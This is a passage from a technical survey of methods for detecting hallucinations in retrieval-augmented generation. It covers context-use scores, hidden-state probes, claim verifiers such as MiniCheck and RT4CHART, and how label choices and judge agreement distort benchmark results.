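ReDeEP and LUMINA both treat low use of the context as a sign of hallucination. This makes sense if the passages are relevant and correct, as both papers assume. LUMINA also assumes that the passages are sufficient, which is not true when the evidence is thin.

The invented stadium and song examples show what can go wrong. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at each point and that their embeddings are at right angles. LUMINA's context score is then the square of the change in the answer's probability:

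| Answer | Retrieved passage | Probability, random → retrieved passage | Context score | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne Archer | Altered to name her as the singer | 0.001 → 0.90 | 0.81 | Yes, but false |
| Mill Lane | Names it as the ground | 0.001 → 0.80 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Wembley | Reports a cup final there | 0.01 → 0.20 | 0.04 | No |
| Old Trafford | Names it as the ground | 0.95 → 0.99 | 0.002 | Yes |
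| Old Trafford | History of the club's shirts | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0 | No, but true |
| Recreation Ground | History of the club's shirts | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0 | No, fabricated |

The false answer copied from a misleading passage has the highest score, and the unsupported "Wembley" scores higher than "Old Trafford" does even when a passage names Old Trafford. The last two answers both score zero, though one is reliable recall and the other is fabricated. So low use of the context doesn't show that an answer lacks support, let alone that the model made it up.

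The internal score might separate the last two cases, but its meaning is uncertain. Sun and colleagues found that their parametric knowledge score was lower when the model had learned the right answer than when it hallucinated. This result fits poorly with the idea that the score measures reliance on memory. It may instead measure how much the prediction is still changing in the late layers, which could be a sign of guessing.

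Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 50 of LUMINA's false alarms and attributed 24% of them to low-quality documents. In the cases the researchers read themselves, the answering model had either said that it couldn't answer or filled in details from memory. A system that discards flagged answers would therefore also discard proper abstentions.

### Hidden states when the passages are useless

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared models' hidden states when the prompt contained no document, a relevant document, a random one, or a distracting one, which is on topic but lacks the answer. They used three models with 17 to 80 billion parameters and examined the final layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer.

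One might expect a relevant document to change the hidden state most, since it adds information. Instead, random documents moved it furthest from its position without a document, while relevant and distracting ones left it fairly close. The further it moved, the more often the model abstained. The shift largely disappeared in base models, which have not had the later training to follow instructions. The table shows how Gemma3-27B handled TriviaQA questions that it could answer without documents:

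| Correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Relevant | Distracting | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.4 / 4.2 / 3.4 | 79.5 / 15.8 / 4.7 | 89.4 / 6.8 / 3.8 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 90.4 / 6.5 / 3.1 | 8.5 / 29.7 / 61.8 | 1.7 / 0.7 / 97.6 |

With a random document, the base model mostly ignored the context and was right 89.4% of the time, so its recall was reliable even though it made little use of the context. The tuned model abstained on nearly all of these questions, which leaves few wrong answers for a detector to find. Distracting documents are the harder problem, because with them the tuned model gave wrong answers to 29.7% of questions it could otherwise answer. In the plots, the hidden states for distracting documents lie close to those for relevant documents. However, the plots show only the two directions in which hidden states vary most, and a probe trained on labelled examples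 might find a difference in other directions.

### Reading another model's answer

All these methods need access to a model's internals, which an operator doesn't have for a closed model behind an API. The operator can instead probe a separate open model, as Tan and colleagues did with their second model, but give it the context as well as the question and the finished answer. The open model's hidden states can be used to assess whether the context supports the answer, but not whether the original model remembered a claim or made it up.

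In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) average an observer model's hidden states over the answer's tokens at one middle layer. They reduce the average to 512 numbers and apply a linear probe trained on 15,090 RAGTruth answers. With observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 test answers from six models. Scores were also high within tasks, at 0.858 to 0.870 for question answering and 0.770 to 0.838 for summaries, so recognising the task can't explain the result. The probe could still benefit from recognising which model wrote an answer, since the models' hallucination rates ranged from about 10% to over 50%, but leaving a model's answers out of the training data lowered AUROC by only about 0.02.

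Asking the same observers directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC of just 0.418 to 0.728. The gap depends on the prompt and the judge, as Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, show with small Qwen3 observers:

| AUROC | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, hidden states | 0.869 | 0.846 | 0.807 |
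| Qwen3-4B, hidden states and attention | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3-4B as a judge, best of four prompts | 0.769 | 0.799 | 0.753 |
| Qwen3.5-9B as a judge | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.786 |
| Wording of the answer alone | 0.726 | 0.663 | 0.658 |

The researchers trained the probes on labeled examples from each dataset, but for the judges they used labels only to choose prompts and thresholds. A newer, larger judge still beat the 4-billion-parameter probe on RAGTruth. The attention features in the second row record how strongly each head concentrates on its few most-attended tokens, but not which tokens these are, so they improve detection without directly measuring attention to the passage.

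These detectors take little compute to run once trained. Computing the attention statistics for five published methods made a pass through Qwen3-8B 16% slower for texts of 2,000 tokens and 1.4% slower for texts of 35,000.

### Transfer to new data, models and evidence

Small changes affect internal detectors much less than a new dataset does. In *HACK* (2025), linear probes lost less than 5% when only the prompt setting changed. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe that scored 0.795 on RAGTruth as a whole but 0.514 on SQuAD. ReDeEP's AUROC on Dolly was 0.622 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.501 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

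Volodichev and colleagues tested how well detection methods transfer among the six sources in HaluBench. A simplified Lookback Lens, which averages the ratios of at most ten heads, lost 0.15 AUROC on average and fell to 0.51. INTRYGUE, which combines token entropy with attention, lost at most 0.01, but its AUROC was only 0.38 to 0.41 on DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic. No method they tested exceeded 0.53 on financial filings.

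Moving a detector to another model is difficult because attention heads in the same position can have different functions in different models. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios for one hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The correlation between heads in matching positions was 0.04. Chuang and colleagues' classifier had scored 0.735 to 0.782 when moved from the 7B to the 13B version of Llama 2, but only after they fitted a conversion between the two sets of heads and gave it the boundaries of the invented parts.

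LEMON is a network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. The researchers tested it on each of six models after training it on the other five. On RAGTruth, its average AUROC was 0.694, compared with 0.598 for token probabilities, 0.515 for Lookback Lens and 0.514 for a hidden-state probe. Designing for transfer therefore helps, though 0.694 is well below what probes achieve with training data from the same source.

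There is much less evidence on transfer to thinner context. Yeh and colleagues removed up to 30% of the sentences from RAGTruth's documents before computing LUMINA's scores. The area under the precision-recall curve stayed about the same for three of four models but dropped by more than 0.1 for Llama-2-13B. However, the answers and their labels came from the complete documents, so the test measures how well LUMINA works when it is given only part of the evidence the model had. It doesn't measure whether LUMINA detects what a model invents when the model itself lacks evidence. HalluRAG does include unanswerable questions, but Yeh and colleagues left them out.

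## Checking each claim against the source text

Confidence scores, repeated answers and most internal signals measure how a model behaved while writing an answer. A verifier compares the finished text with the context instead, so it can check any model's answers. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that a reader could check one at a time.
2. Find the passage closest to each claim, for example by comparing embeddings.
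3. Decide whether that passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent about it.

Suppose a chatbot has only the visa fee passage and replies, "The surcharge for your two-year student visa is £1,552, at £767 a year, and it covers dental treatment."

| Claim | What the passage contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The surcharge for a two-year student visa is £1,552 | £1,552 for a two-year visa | Supported |
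| The student rate is £767 a year | £776 a year | Contradicted |
| The surcharge covers dental treatment | Nothing on what the surcharge covers | Silent |

The whole answer is therefore unsupported. The wording of a claim can also change the result. If the splitting step dropped "two-year" from the first claim, the passage would no longer clearly support it.

The fee passage is the nearest text to all three claims, so closeness alone can't separate them. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested this by counting a sentence as covered if its embedding was similar enough to that of any passage. On 875 answers, the share of covered sentences had an AUROC of only 0.589 for detecting hallucinations. A hallucinated GPT-4 answer about cleaning under a laptop's keys got the maximum on a related score because its phrasing closely followed the passages. GPT-4's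 hallucinated answers scored higher on average than its supported ones, though at its usual error rate the test set would contain only about six hallucinated GPT-4 answers.

### What people marked in RAGTruth

Shen's answers came from RAGTruth, the most common test of verifiers. To build it, Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 prompts to six models from 2023. Each prompt asked the model to answer an everyday question using three retrieved passages, summarize a news article, or describe a restaurant or bar based on structured data and reviews.

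Two people with degrees in English, communications or a related field read each answer separately and highlighted any hallucinated words. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination and 78.8% of the time on which words were hallucinated. Answers got a third review if the two differed considerably. The final labels showed at least one hallucination in 43.1% of the answers.

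The labels separate conflicts from baseless information. One passage gives 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, so an answer of 20 to 32 weeks conflicts with it. A statement that a restaurant takes credit cards is baseless if the data don't mention cards. Each kind can be evident or subtle. Subtle conflicts include replacing a word with one that implies a different severity, and subtle baseless information includes inferred details and sentiments.

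Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions. The two are easy to confuse when a data field is empty. For example, some models treated an empty field for outdoor seating as a "no". This is labeled baseless, because a missing value doesn't show that the restaurant has no outdoor seating.

### Entailment models, trained checkers and judges

Entailment models learn from pairs of short texts, labelled by whether one follows from the other. *MiniCheck* (2024) argues that such models perform poorly on claims that contain several facts or depend on several sentences, and it creates better training data to address this. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish the fact only when combined, then writes a document that includes them. Removing one of the sentences produces a nearly identical document that no longer supports the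 claim.

The researchers tested this on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten human-labelled datasets. A 770-million-parameter model trained on ordinary entailment data had a balanced accuracy of 61.4%. The same base model trained with the new examples reached 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

Later checkers have improved on this only slightly. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a 1-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and reports 78.1% on a larger version of the benchmark, compared with 77.4% for a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and 75.9% for GPT-4o. Scores vary far more with the type of material than they do between these models. In *HalluGuard*'s (2025) breakdown, the larger MiniCheck ranges from 59.2% on one dataset to 88.0% on another, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet covers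 nearly the same range. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims outside the benchmark, ThinknCheck scored 64.7% and the larger MiniCheck scored 50.0%, which is no better than chance.

Other checkers skip claim splitting. LettuceDetect, which Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, introduced, reads the passages, question and answer together and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. Its larger version has 396 million parameters, and the system can check 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. The table compares methods by how well they flag RAGTruth answers that contain a hallucination:

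| F1 on RAGTruth | Type | Questions | Summaries | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS faithfulness | Claim splitting with a judge model | 35.7 | 40.8 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Judge model | 45.6 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Luna | Trained checker built on an entailment model | 51.3 | 52.5 | 65.4 |
| LettuceDetect, large | Small trained checker | 70.2 | 59.7 | 79.2 |
| RAG-HAT | Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 74.8 | 67.6 | 83.9 |

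The last two methods have an advantage because they were trained on answers from RAGTruth's training set. GPT-4-turbo's main fault was false alarms. It caught 90.6% of the hallucinated answers to questions, but two out of three answers it flagged were fine. It is also an old model, and the newer judge that Volodichev and colleagues tested beat their trained probes on RAGTruth questions, so the gap between judges and trained checkers has probably narrowed.

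A checker can also help a system choose between answers. Niu and colleagues took one answer from each of two weak models and used a trained detector to pick between them. Choosing the answer with fewer detected hallucinations lowered the hallucination rate to 41.1%, from 52.4% when choosing at random. Accepting only answers with no detected hallucination lowered it to 19.3%, but left 122 of 450 prompts without an answer.

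Checkers trained on prose can fail on other material. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) tested them on answers from coding agents. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck flagged every hallucinated answer, but half of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated. A new 2-billion-parameter version of LettuceDetect had an F1 of 0.835, compared with 0.700 for the best large judge model. On RAGTruth it scored 81.8, below RAG-HAT.

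### Checking in parts and then as a whole

MiniCheck decides whether a claim is supported by checking it against one document at a time, so it can miss a claim that needs facts from two. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, address this by checking every claim twice:

1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims without seeing the context, so that the passages can't influence how it words them.
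2. A judge model compares each claim with overlapping blocks of 25 sentences from the context. One contradicting block makes the provisional label "contradicted". Otherwise, one supporting block is enough for "supported", and if there is neither, the label is "baseless".
3. The judge then reads the whole context and confirms or changes the label. The provisional result only tells it where to look.
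4. The system flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or baseless.

In the paper's example, an answer about a software trial claims that verified new users can get one seven-day extension. One source sentence limits the extension to the free trial, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives its length. No short block contains all three sentences, so the provisional label is "baseless". The second check combines them and changes the label to "supported", because the passages have to be judged together, as in sufficiency tests.

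Yu and colleagues tested the method on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth, because the original labellers had missed many hallucinations. Relabelling raised the number of passages marked as hallucinations in RAGTruth++'s 408 answers from 86 to 865. Yu's team built the other version, RAGTruth-Enhance, themselves.

| Precision / recall / F1 | RAGTruth++ | RAGTruth-Enhance |
|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 0.845 / 0.718 / 0.776 | 0.781 / 0.920 / 0.845 |
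| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 0.808 / 0.983 / 0.887 | 0.663 / 0.992 / 0.795 |
| Vectara, a commercial checker | 1.000 / 0.269 / 0.424 | 0.894 / 0.608 / 0.724 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 / 0.233 / 0.371 | 0.907 / 0.545 / 0.681 |

RT4CHART finds far more of the newly marked errors, but its lead on RAGTruth-Enhance is smaller than it looks. Judging by the published counts, roughly 60% of the answers in that set are hallucinated, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.75, higher than Vectara's or LettuceDetect's. By the same estimate, RT4CHART wrongly flags about 40% of the faithful answers with GPT-4o mini and around 80% with GLM-4.7. The labels may also favour RT4CHART, because a language model chose which answers the researchers would review and LettuceDetect was trained on the original labels.

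Splitting an answer into claims is most useful for showing a reader which part is wrong, and helps less with deciding whether the answer contains an error. When GPT-4o mini read each RAGTruth++ answer whole and listed the hallucinated parts, its F1 for flagging answers was 0.727, not far below RT4CHART's 0.776. But its F1 for locating the hallucinated text was 0.081, compared with RT4CHART's 0.404. In the MiniCheck tests, splitting sentences into separate facts hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy (75.6% with splitting, 75.3% without) and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4 points, while multiplying the cost by two to four.

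Many of the errors that the original labellers missed are small. One article reports that an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the summary gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another summary states an article's tentative legal reasoning as settled fact. RT4CHART also sometimes misses such changes in certainty. In Mohammadi's test, the same kind of overstatement remained after he told the models to use only the material.

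### Silence and contradiction are different problems

MiniCheck, like many verifiers, labels a claim "unsupported" whether the source contradicts it or provides no basis for it. This label is enough to decide whether to flag an answer, but a single score can hide that a verifier detects one kind of error and misses the other.

Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, report the two separately. Their detector hides one token of the answer at a time and tries to recover it from the source. It compares the network's representation of the gap with that of every token in the source, and the highest similarity becomes the confidence score. It flags a word if all the word's tokens score below 0.68. The table shows what share of the hallucinated text in RAGTruth it caught, counted in characters:

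| Recall | Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Evident baseless information | 87.6% | 50.1% |
| Subtle baseless information | 91.2% | 37.7% |
| Evident conflict | 14.0% | 16.6% |
| Subtle conflict | None in the test | 18.3% |

The method detects words that have no counterpart in the source. In the visa answer, "dental treatment" has no counterpart, so the method should flag it. The wrong rate of £767 is harder to detect because the source gives a similar figure, £776, with nearly the same words around it. A contradiction has to be about something the source discusses, so any method based on similarity has trouble distinguishing it from a supported claim.

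In one of the paper's examples, a pharmacists' association opposes laws that require or prohibit pharmacists' participation in executions. According to the answer, the association "urged" laws prohibiting participation. The detector matched "urged" with "oppose", the right place in the source, but scored "urged" 0.787 and let it pass. The detector does catch some conflicts, such as an answer with "twenty or more" employees where the source has "four to fifteen". In that case, "twenty" scored 0.471.

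The lower recall on summaries is harder to explain. Conflicts make up about a third of the hallucinated text in summaries and only 7% in answers to questions, but with the same mix as the questions, recall on summaries would rise only from 38% to about 45%, compared with 83% on questions. Most of the difference comes from baseless claims, and Yamada and Arase don't give a direct reason for it. An invented detail in a news summary often involves people and events that the article describes at length, so it may have more near matches in the source. The detector also had fewer examples to learn from, since 3.0% of the summary text in its training data was hallucinated, compared with 8.6% for questions. It uses the same threshold for both tasks.

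The detector's high recall on baseless claims also came with lower precision. On questions, only 40.9% of the text it flagged was hallucinated, compared with 66.9% for LettuceDetect, which caught 62.1% of the hallucinated text overall.

Contradictions remain hard to detect, even for a method that looks for them explicitly. On RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART found 40.9% of the answers that contained contradictions, and 62.9% of its contradiction verdicts were right. A single prompt to the same judge model found 27.5% of those answers.

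One sentence can be enough to show that the context contradicts a claim, but a verifier must read the whole context to conclude that it neither supports nor contradicts the claim. The effect of RT4CHART's second check, which reads the whole context, is consistent with this. On RAGTruth-Enhance, the check raised the F1 for baseless claims by 0.205, although the F1 for flagging answers stayed at 0.845.

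The two verdicts also require different repairs. A system can correct £767 using the passage it already has, but it has to delete the dental claim or look for another source.

### When the verifier has poor evidence

Most tests of verifiers provide text relevant to the claim. In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the verifier's evidence is missing or wrong. They built 646 pairs of medical answers, each with a correct and a false version that mostly differ by a small edit. In one pair, the correct answer reports increased mortality in people with head injuries, and the false one changes "with" to "without". GPT-4o wrote both versions, so a detector can't succeed by distinguishing human writing from a model's. The researchers kept only false answers that a judge model had chosen over the correct ones.

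Each verifier labels one answer at a time as correct or fabricated. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Random guessing scores about 50, and giving every answer the same label scores 33.3.

| Macro F1 | Correct passage | Passage found by search | No passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 89.5 | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 68.2 | 57.4 | 35.0 |

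A test that always provides the correct passage would therefore rate GPT-4o at 91, although it does only slightly better than guessing when it has to rely on what it knows. (The paper's abstract describes a fall from 91% to about 35%, but this combines GPT-4o's best result with Qwen's worst.)

Kwok and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last column to the verifier relying on the wrong passage, but there may be a simpler reason. A passage about something else supports neither the correct answer nor the false one, so a verifier that checks support should reject both. It would then score 33.3 here, because the benchmark grades it on whether the answers are true. In a related test, answers paired with wrong passages scored 33.4. Part of the drop may therefore come from the verifier correctly rejecting unsupported answers, which the benchmark counts as an error when the answer is true.

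The results also don't show how often poor evidence occurs in practice, because the wrong passages were substituted deliberately. A simple keyword search found the right passage for 93% to 97% of the questions, which is why the second column is so close to the first.

Three annotators with biomedical training also struggled. For each of 120 pairs, they saw the question, a retrieved excerpt and both answers, and their majority verdict scored 53.3. A check of the disputed pairs against the full source documents confirmed a real factual error in 85.8% of the false answers, so the excerpts often lacked the information needed to identify the error. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's score of 89.5 unless the models' passages contained more information than the annotators' excerpts.

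Detection rates also varied with the type of edit. One detector that used evidence caught 58.8% of added or removed negations, compared with 76.5% of changed numbers and 82.4% of reversed directions, such as "higher" for "lower". Adding or removing a negation can reverse a claim without changing any of its medical terms, which makes the contradiction particularly hard to detect.

The researchers had the verifier abstain when the question and passage shared too few distinctive words. On an equal mixture of correct and wrong passages, macro F1 rose from 61.0 to 74.2 when the verifier answered only the better-matched half. But the wrong passages were easy to recognise because their average similarity to the question was only 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correct ones. Thin evidence is more commonly an on-topic passage that lacks the answer, and such a passage could easily pass this check.

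### Letting the verifier search

A verifier with too little evidence can look for more. The SemEval-2025 competition on hallucinated text, which Lee and Yu also entered, is a useful comparison because teams had to find their own evidence. The scores below again measure overlap with the text that people had marked.

Searching Wikipedia made one team's results slightly worse. In *FENJI at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Alberts, Bruinier and colleagues (2025) looked up the names in each question, picked the five most similar excerpts and asked FLAN-T5, a small older model, to identify the hallucinated text. In English, the overlap fell from 0.19 without the excerpts to 0.15 with them. Across the fourteen languages, it fell in six, rose in three and stayed the same in five.

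Alberts and colleagues found that the search often returned text about one noun in the question rather than the question as a whole. For example, a general description of arthropods may not help answer whether all arthropods have antennae. However, the model was too weak for this to be good evidence against searching. For comparison, marking the entire answer as hallucinated would have scored 0.35 in English.

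Huang, He and colleagues (2025), the team with the best average ranking, got the opposite result in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*. They used a commercial search service and GPT-4o mini, and adding the search results raised the overlap in English from 0.44 to 0.56. Searching for the claims in the answer instead of for the question worked about equally well, at 0.55. Abdallah and El-Beltagy (2025), in *HalluSearch at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, also split answers into claims and searched for evidence, and came fourth in English.

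How a system uses the retrieved text also matters. *RaggedyFive at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Heerema, Krooneman and colleagues, 2025) reports a noticeable improvement when that text was used as the premise of an entailment check. Together, these entries suggest that searching helps if the results are relevant to the claim and the verifier can compare the two.

The aim in the competition was to find factual errors, so any reliable source would do. To check whether an answer was supported, however, the verifier has to compare it with the context that the model had when it wrote the answer. Suppose the verifier in the visa example searches and finds UWE Bristol's guide. The label for the claim that the surcharge covers dental treatment changes from "silent" to "contradicted", so the verifier knows that the claim is false. If the chatbot had instead replied that students still pay for prescriptions,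 the guide would confirm the claim, but that answer would still be unsupported because the chatbot didn't have the guide when it wrote it.

A system that replaces the old verdict with the new one would record a lucky guess as a sourced answer. It can avoid this by keeping both verdicts, one for the original context and one for the evidence found later. It can also use the guide to write a new, supported answer that cites the guide.

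Searching is most useful when the context itself is misleading. For example, a second source that names Tami Lynn would reveal the error in the altered passage about Anne Archer. But if the search returns only pages that copied the altered passage, the verifier will count one supporting source as several.

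## Audits of labels, judges and benchmarks

Every accuracy figure for a detector comes from comparing its output with labels. The labels may come from people, a formula that counts shared words, or a judge model, and all three make mistakes. A detector's score can therefore change by many points when only the labels change.

### Whether absence counts as hallucination

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much depends on a single labelling rule. They drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA (a set designed to elicit common misconceptions) and had three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer each one. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where the short answer key did not settle a claim. A second person labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90.3%.

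Seven judge models then labelled the same answers under two rules. The faithfulness rule penalises any claim that the answer key lacks, while the factual rule penalises such a claim only if it is false. GPT-5-mini received each rule in a short and a long form, to separate the effect of the rule from that of the prompt's layout. Changing the rule flipped 29.6% of its labels in the short form and 34.2% in the long form, while changing only the form flipped 4.3% or 9.9%, depending on the rule. With the short prompts, GPT-5-mini called 73% of the answers hallucinated under the faithfulness rule and 44% under the factual rule, compared with 45% for humans.

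Judges also differed in how strictly they applied the faithfulness rule. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers under the faithfulness rule and 76 under the factual rule. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84 and 54, so it seems to have accepted many true additions that it had been told to flag. An entailment model, which can apply only the faithfulness rule, flagged 468. Weak judges still did poorly under the factual rule. Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401 hallucinated answers, although it had passed a check on six simple cases.

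To confirm that true additions caused the wrong flags, the researchers cut 138 correct answers down to their core, from an average of 48 words to 16. The share that GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged under the faithfulness rule fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

The audit included no detectors, but its counts show how much such labels could distort a detector's measured performance. A detector that matched the human labels on all 900 answers would appear to miss 41% of hallucinations when scored against GPT-5-mini's faithfulness labels, and its balanced accuracy would be 77%.

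The choice of rule matters most when evidence is thin. If the passages contain the answer, they support most of what a correct reply says, and the two rules usually agree. If they don't, most faults are claims that the passages neither support nor contradict, and the two rules label the true ones differently. Many of the correct answers that models gave with insufficient context in Joren and colleagues' study are faults under the faithfulness rule but successes under the factual rule. Valjakka and colleagues object to benchmarks that are meant to measure truth but are labeled by support. They don't object to the faithfulness rule for RAG, where support may be exactly what a benchmark should measure.

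### Labels from word overlap

Many studies label answers with ROUGE-L, a formula that rewards words shared with the answer key in the same order. If the answer has *m* words, the key has *n*, and the longest sequence of words they share in order has *L*, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

A common rule labels an answer hallucinated if it scores below 0.3. Suppose the reference answer is "Mill Lane". The correct answer "The village club plays all of its home matches at Mill Lane" has twelve words and scores 4/14, or 0.29, so the rule labels it hallucinated. The wrong answer "Mill Road" scores 2/4, or 0.5, and passes.

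*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) scored six detectors against ROUGE-L labels and again against labels from GPT-4o-mini. Two models answered questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA without supporting passages. The table gives averages over the three datasets for four of the detectors. EigenScore measures how much a model's hidden states vary across repeated answers, and eRank estimates how many dimensions the hidden states occupy.

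| AUROC, word-overlap labels → judge labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 |

The ranking changed along with the scores. Semantic entropy ranked third for Llama and second for Mistral under word overlap, but first for both under the judge. Perplexity's score with Mistral on NQ-Open fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

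People checked 200 of the answers. ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini each caught 95.7% of those that people judged wrong, but only 40.1% of ROUGE-L's flags were correct, compared with 73.6% of GPT-4o-mini's. Both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed.

The judge labels also have a problem when evidence is thin, because Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. Valjakka's annotators, by contrast, accepted "I am not sure" because it makes no false claim. When the passages don't contain enough evidence to answer a question, a refusal is often the best possible reply, and a benchmark that labels it a hallucination penalises a detector for not flagging it.

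### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually defend a judge model by reporting how often it agrees with people. Suppose a person and a judge each check 100 answers, nearly all of them supported:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Person flags | 1 | 5 |
| Person passes | 5 | 89 |

The judge and the person agree on 90 answers, but the judge found only one of the six faults. A program that passed every answer would agree with the person on 94.

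Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two raters who assign their labels independently at the same rates,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here both raters flag 6% of answers, so $p_e = 0.06^2 + 0.94^2 = 0.887$, and kappa is $(0.90 - 0.887)/(1 - 0.887)$, or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

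Real judges show milder versions of the same gap. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on 90.8% of verdicts about whether an outcome was correct, but kappa was 0.453, which implies chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judge models against human ratings. Scores from 36 of them correlated strongly with the human ratings, but only 27 of those 36 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

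The largest comparison, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), covered 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people picked the better of two chatbot replies or declared a tie, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511.

Chance agreement can explain only part of this gap. With three equally common labels, $p_e$ is one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was only about 10 points.

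Two other findings need no such correction. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong, so a judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. None of the three benchmarks tests hallucination detection. The second finding is that repeating a judgment doesn't validate it. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when given the same pair of replies repeatedly, but swapping their order changed its verdict on 18.9% of the MT-Bench pairs.

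Kappa can also mislead when one label is very common, so it is safer then to report the share of faults a judge misses and the share of good answers it flags. For example, the usual script for loading RewardBench puts the correct reply first in every pair, so all the human labels are the same and every judge gets a kappa of 0, however accurate it is. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order to avoid this.

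### Equal scores, opposite errors

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, did report both. They tested five decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of verdicts instead of writing text, against the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol. Three of the six judges were practically tied on 2,675 RAGTruth answers:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinated answers missed | Other answers flagged | Total cost |
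|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
| jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |

Which one is better depends on how many answers are unsupported. If 5% are unsupported and these error rates carry over, 53% of pplx's flags would be correct, compared with 15% of gpt-6-sol's. If 70% are unsupported, as can happen with thin evidence, 43% of the answers that pplx passes would be unsupported, compared with 16% for gpt-6-sol.

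The 28.8% probably makes gpt-6-sol look worse than it is. Yu and colleagues found that RAGTruth's original labellers had missed many hallucinations, so some of these apparent false alarms may be real errors. Scoring against the original labels penalizes a strict judge for flagging such errors and favours a lenient judge that misses them.

High confidence does not identify the reliable verdicts either. Across five kinds of hallucination, gpt-6-sol gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of at least 0.9, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Confidence was more useful for deciding when to ask a second decision model. On RAGTruth, passing the strongest model's least certain cases to another model raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, at a small fraction of gpt-6-sol's cost. Liu and colleagues chose the share of cases to pass on using the same answers on which they measured accuracy, but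 choosing it on separate answers lowered balanced accuracy by at most about half a point.

The choice of judge can also change a conclusion, as it did when Mohammadi switched from Haiku to Sonnet. GPT-6 Luna scored only 64.0% on RAGTruth when giving a verdict directly, so the weaker result for Joren and colleagues' sufficiency prompt on that model may reflect the model as much as the prompt.

### How a benchmark can flatter a detector

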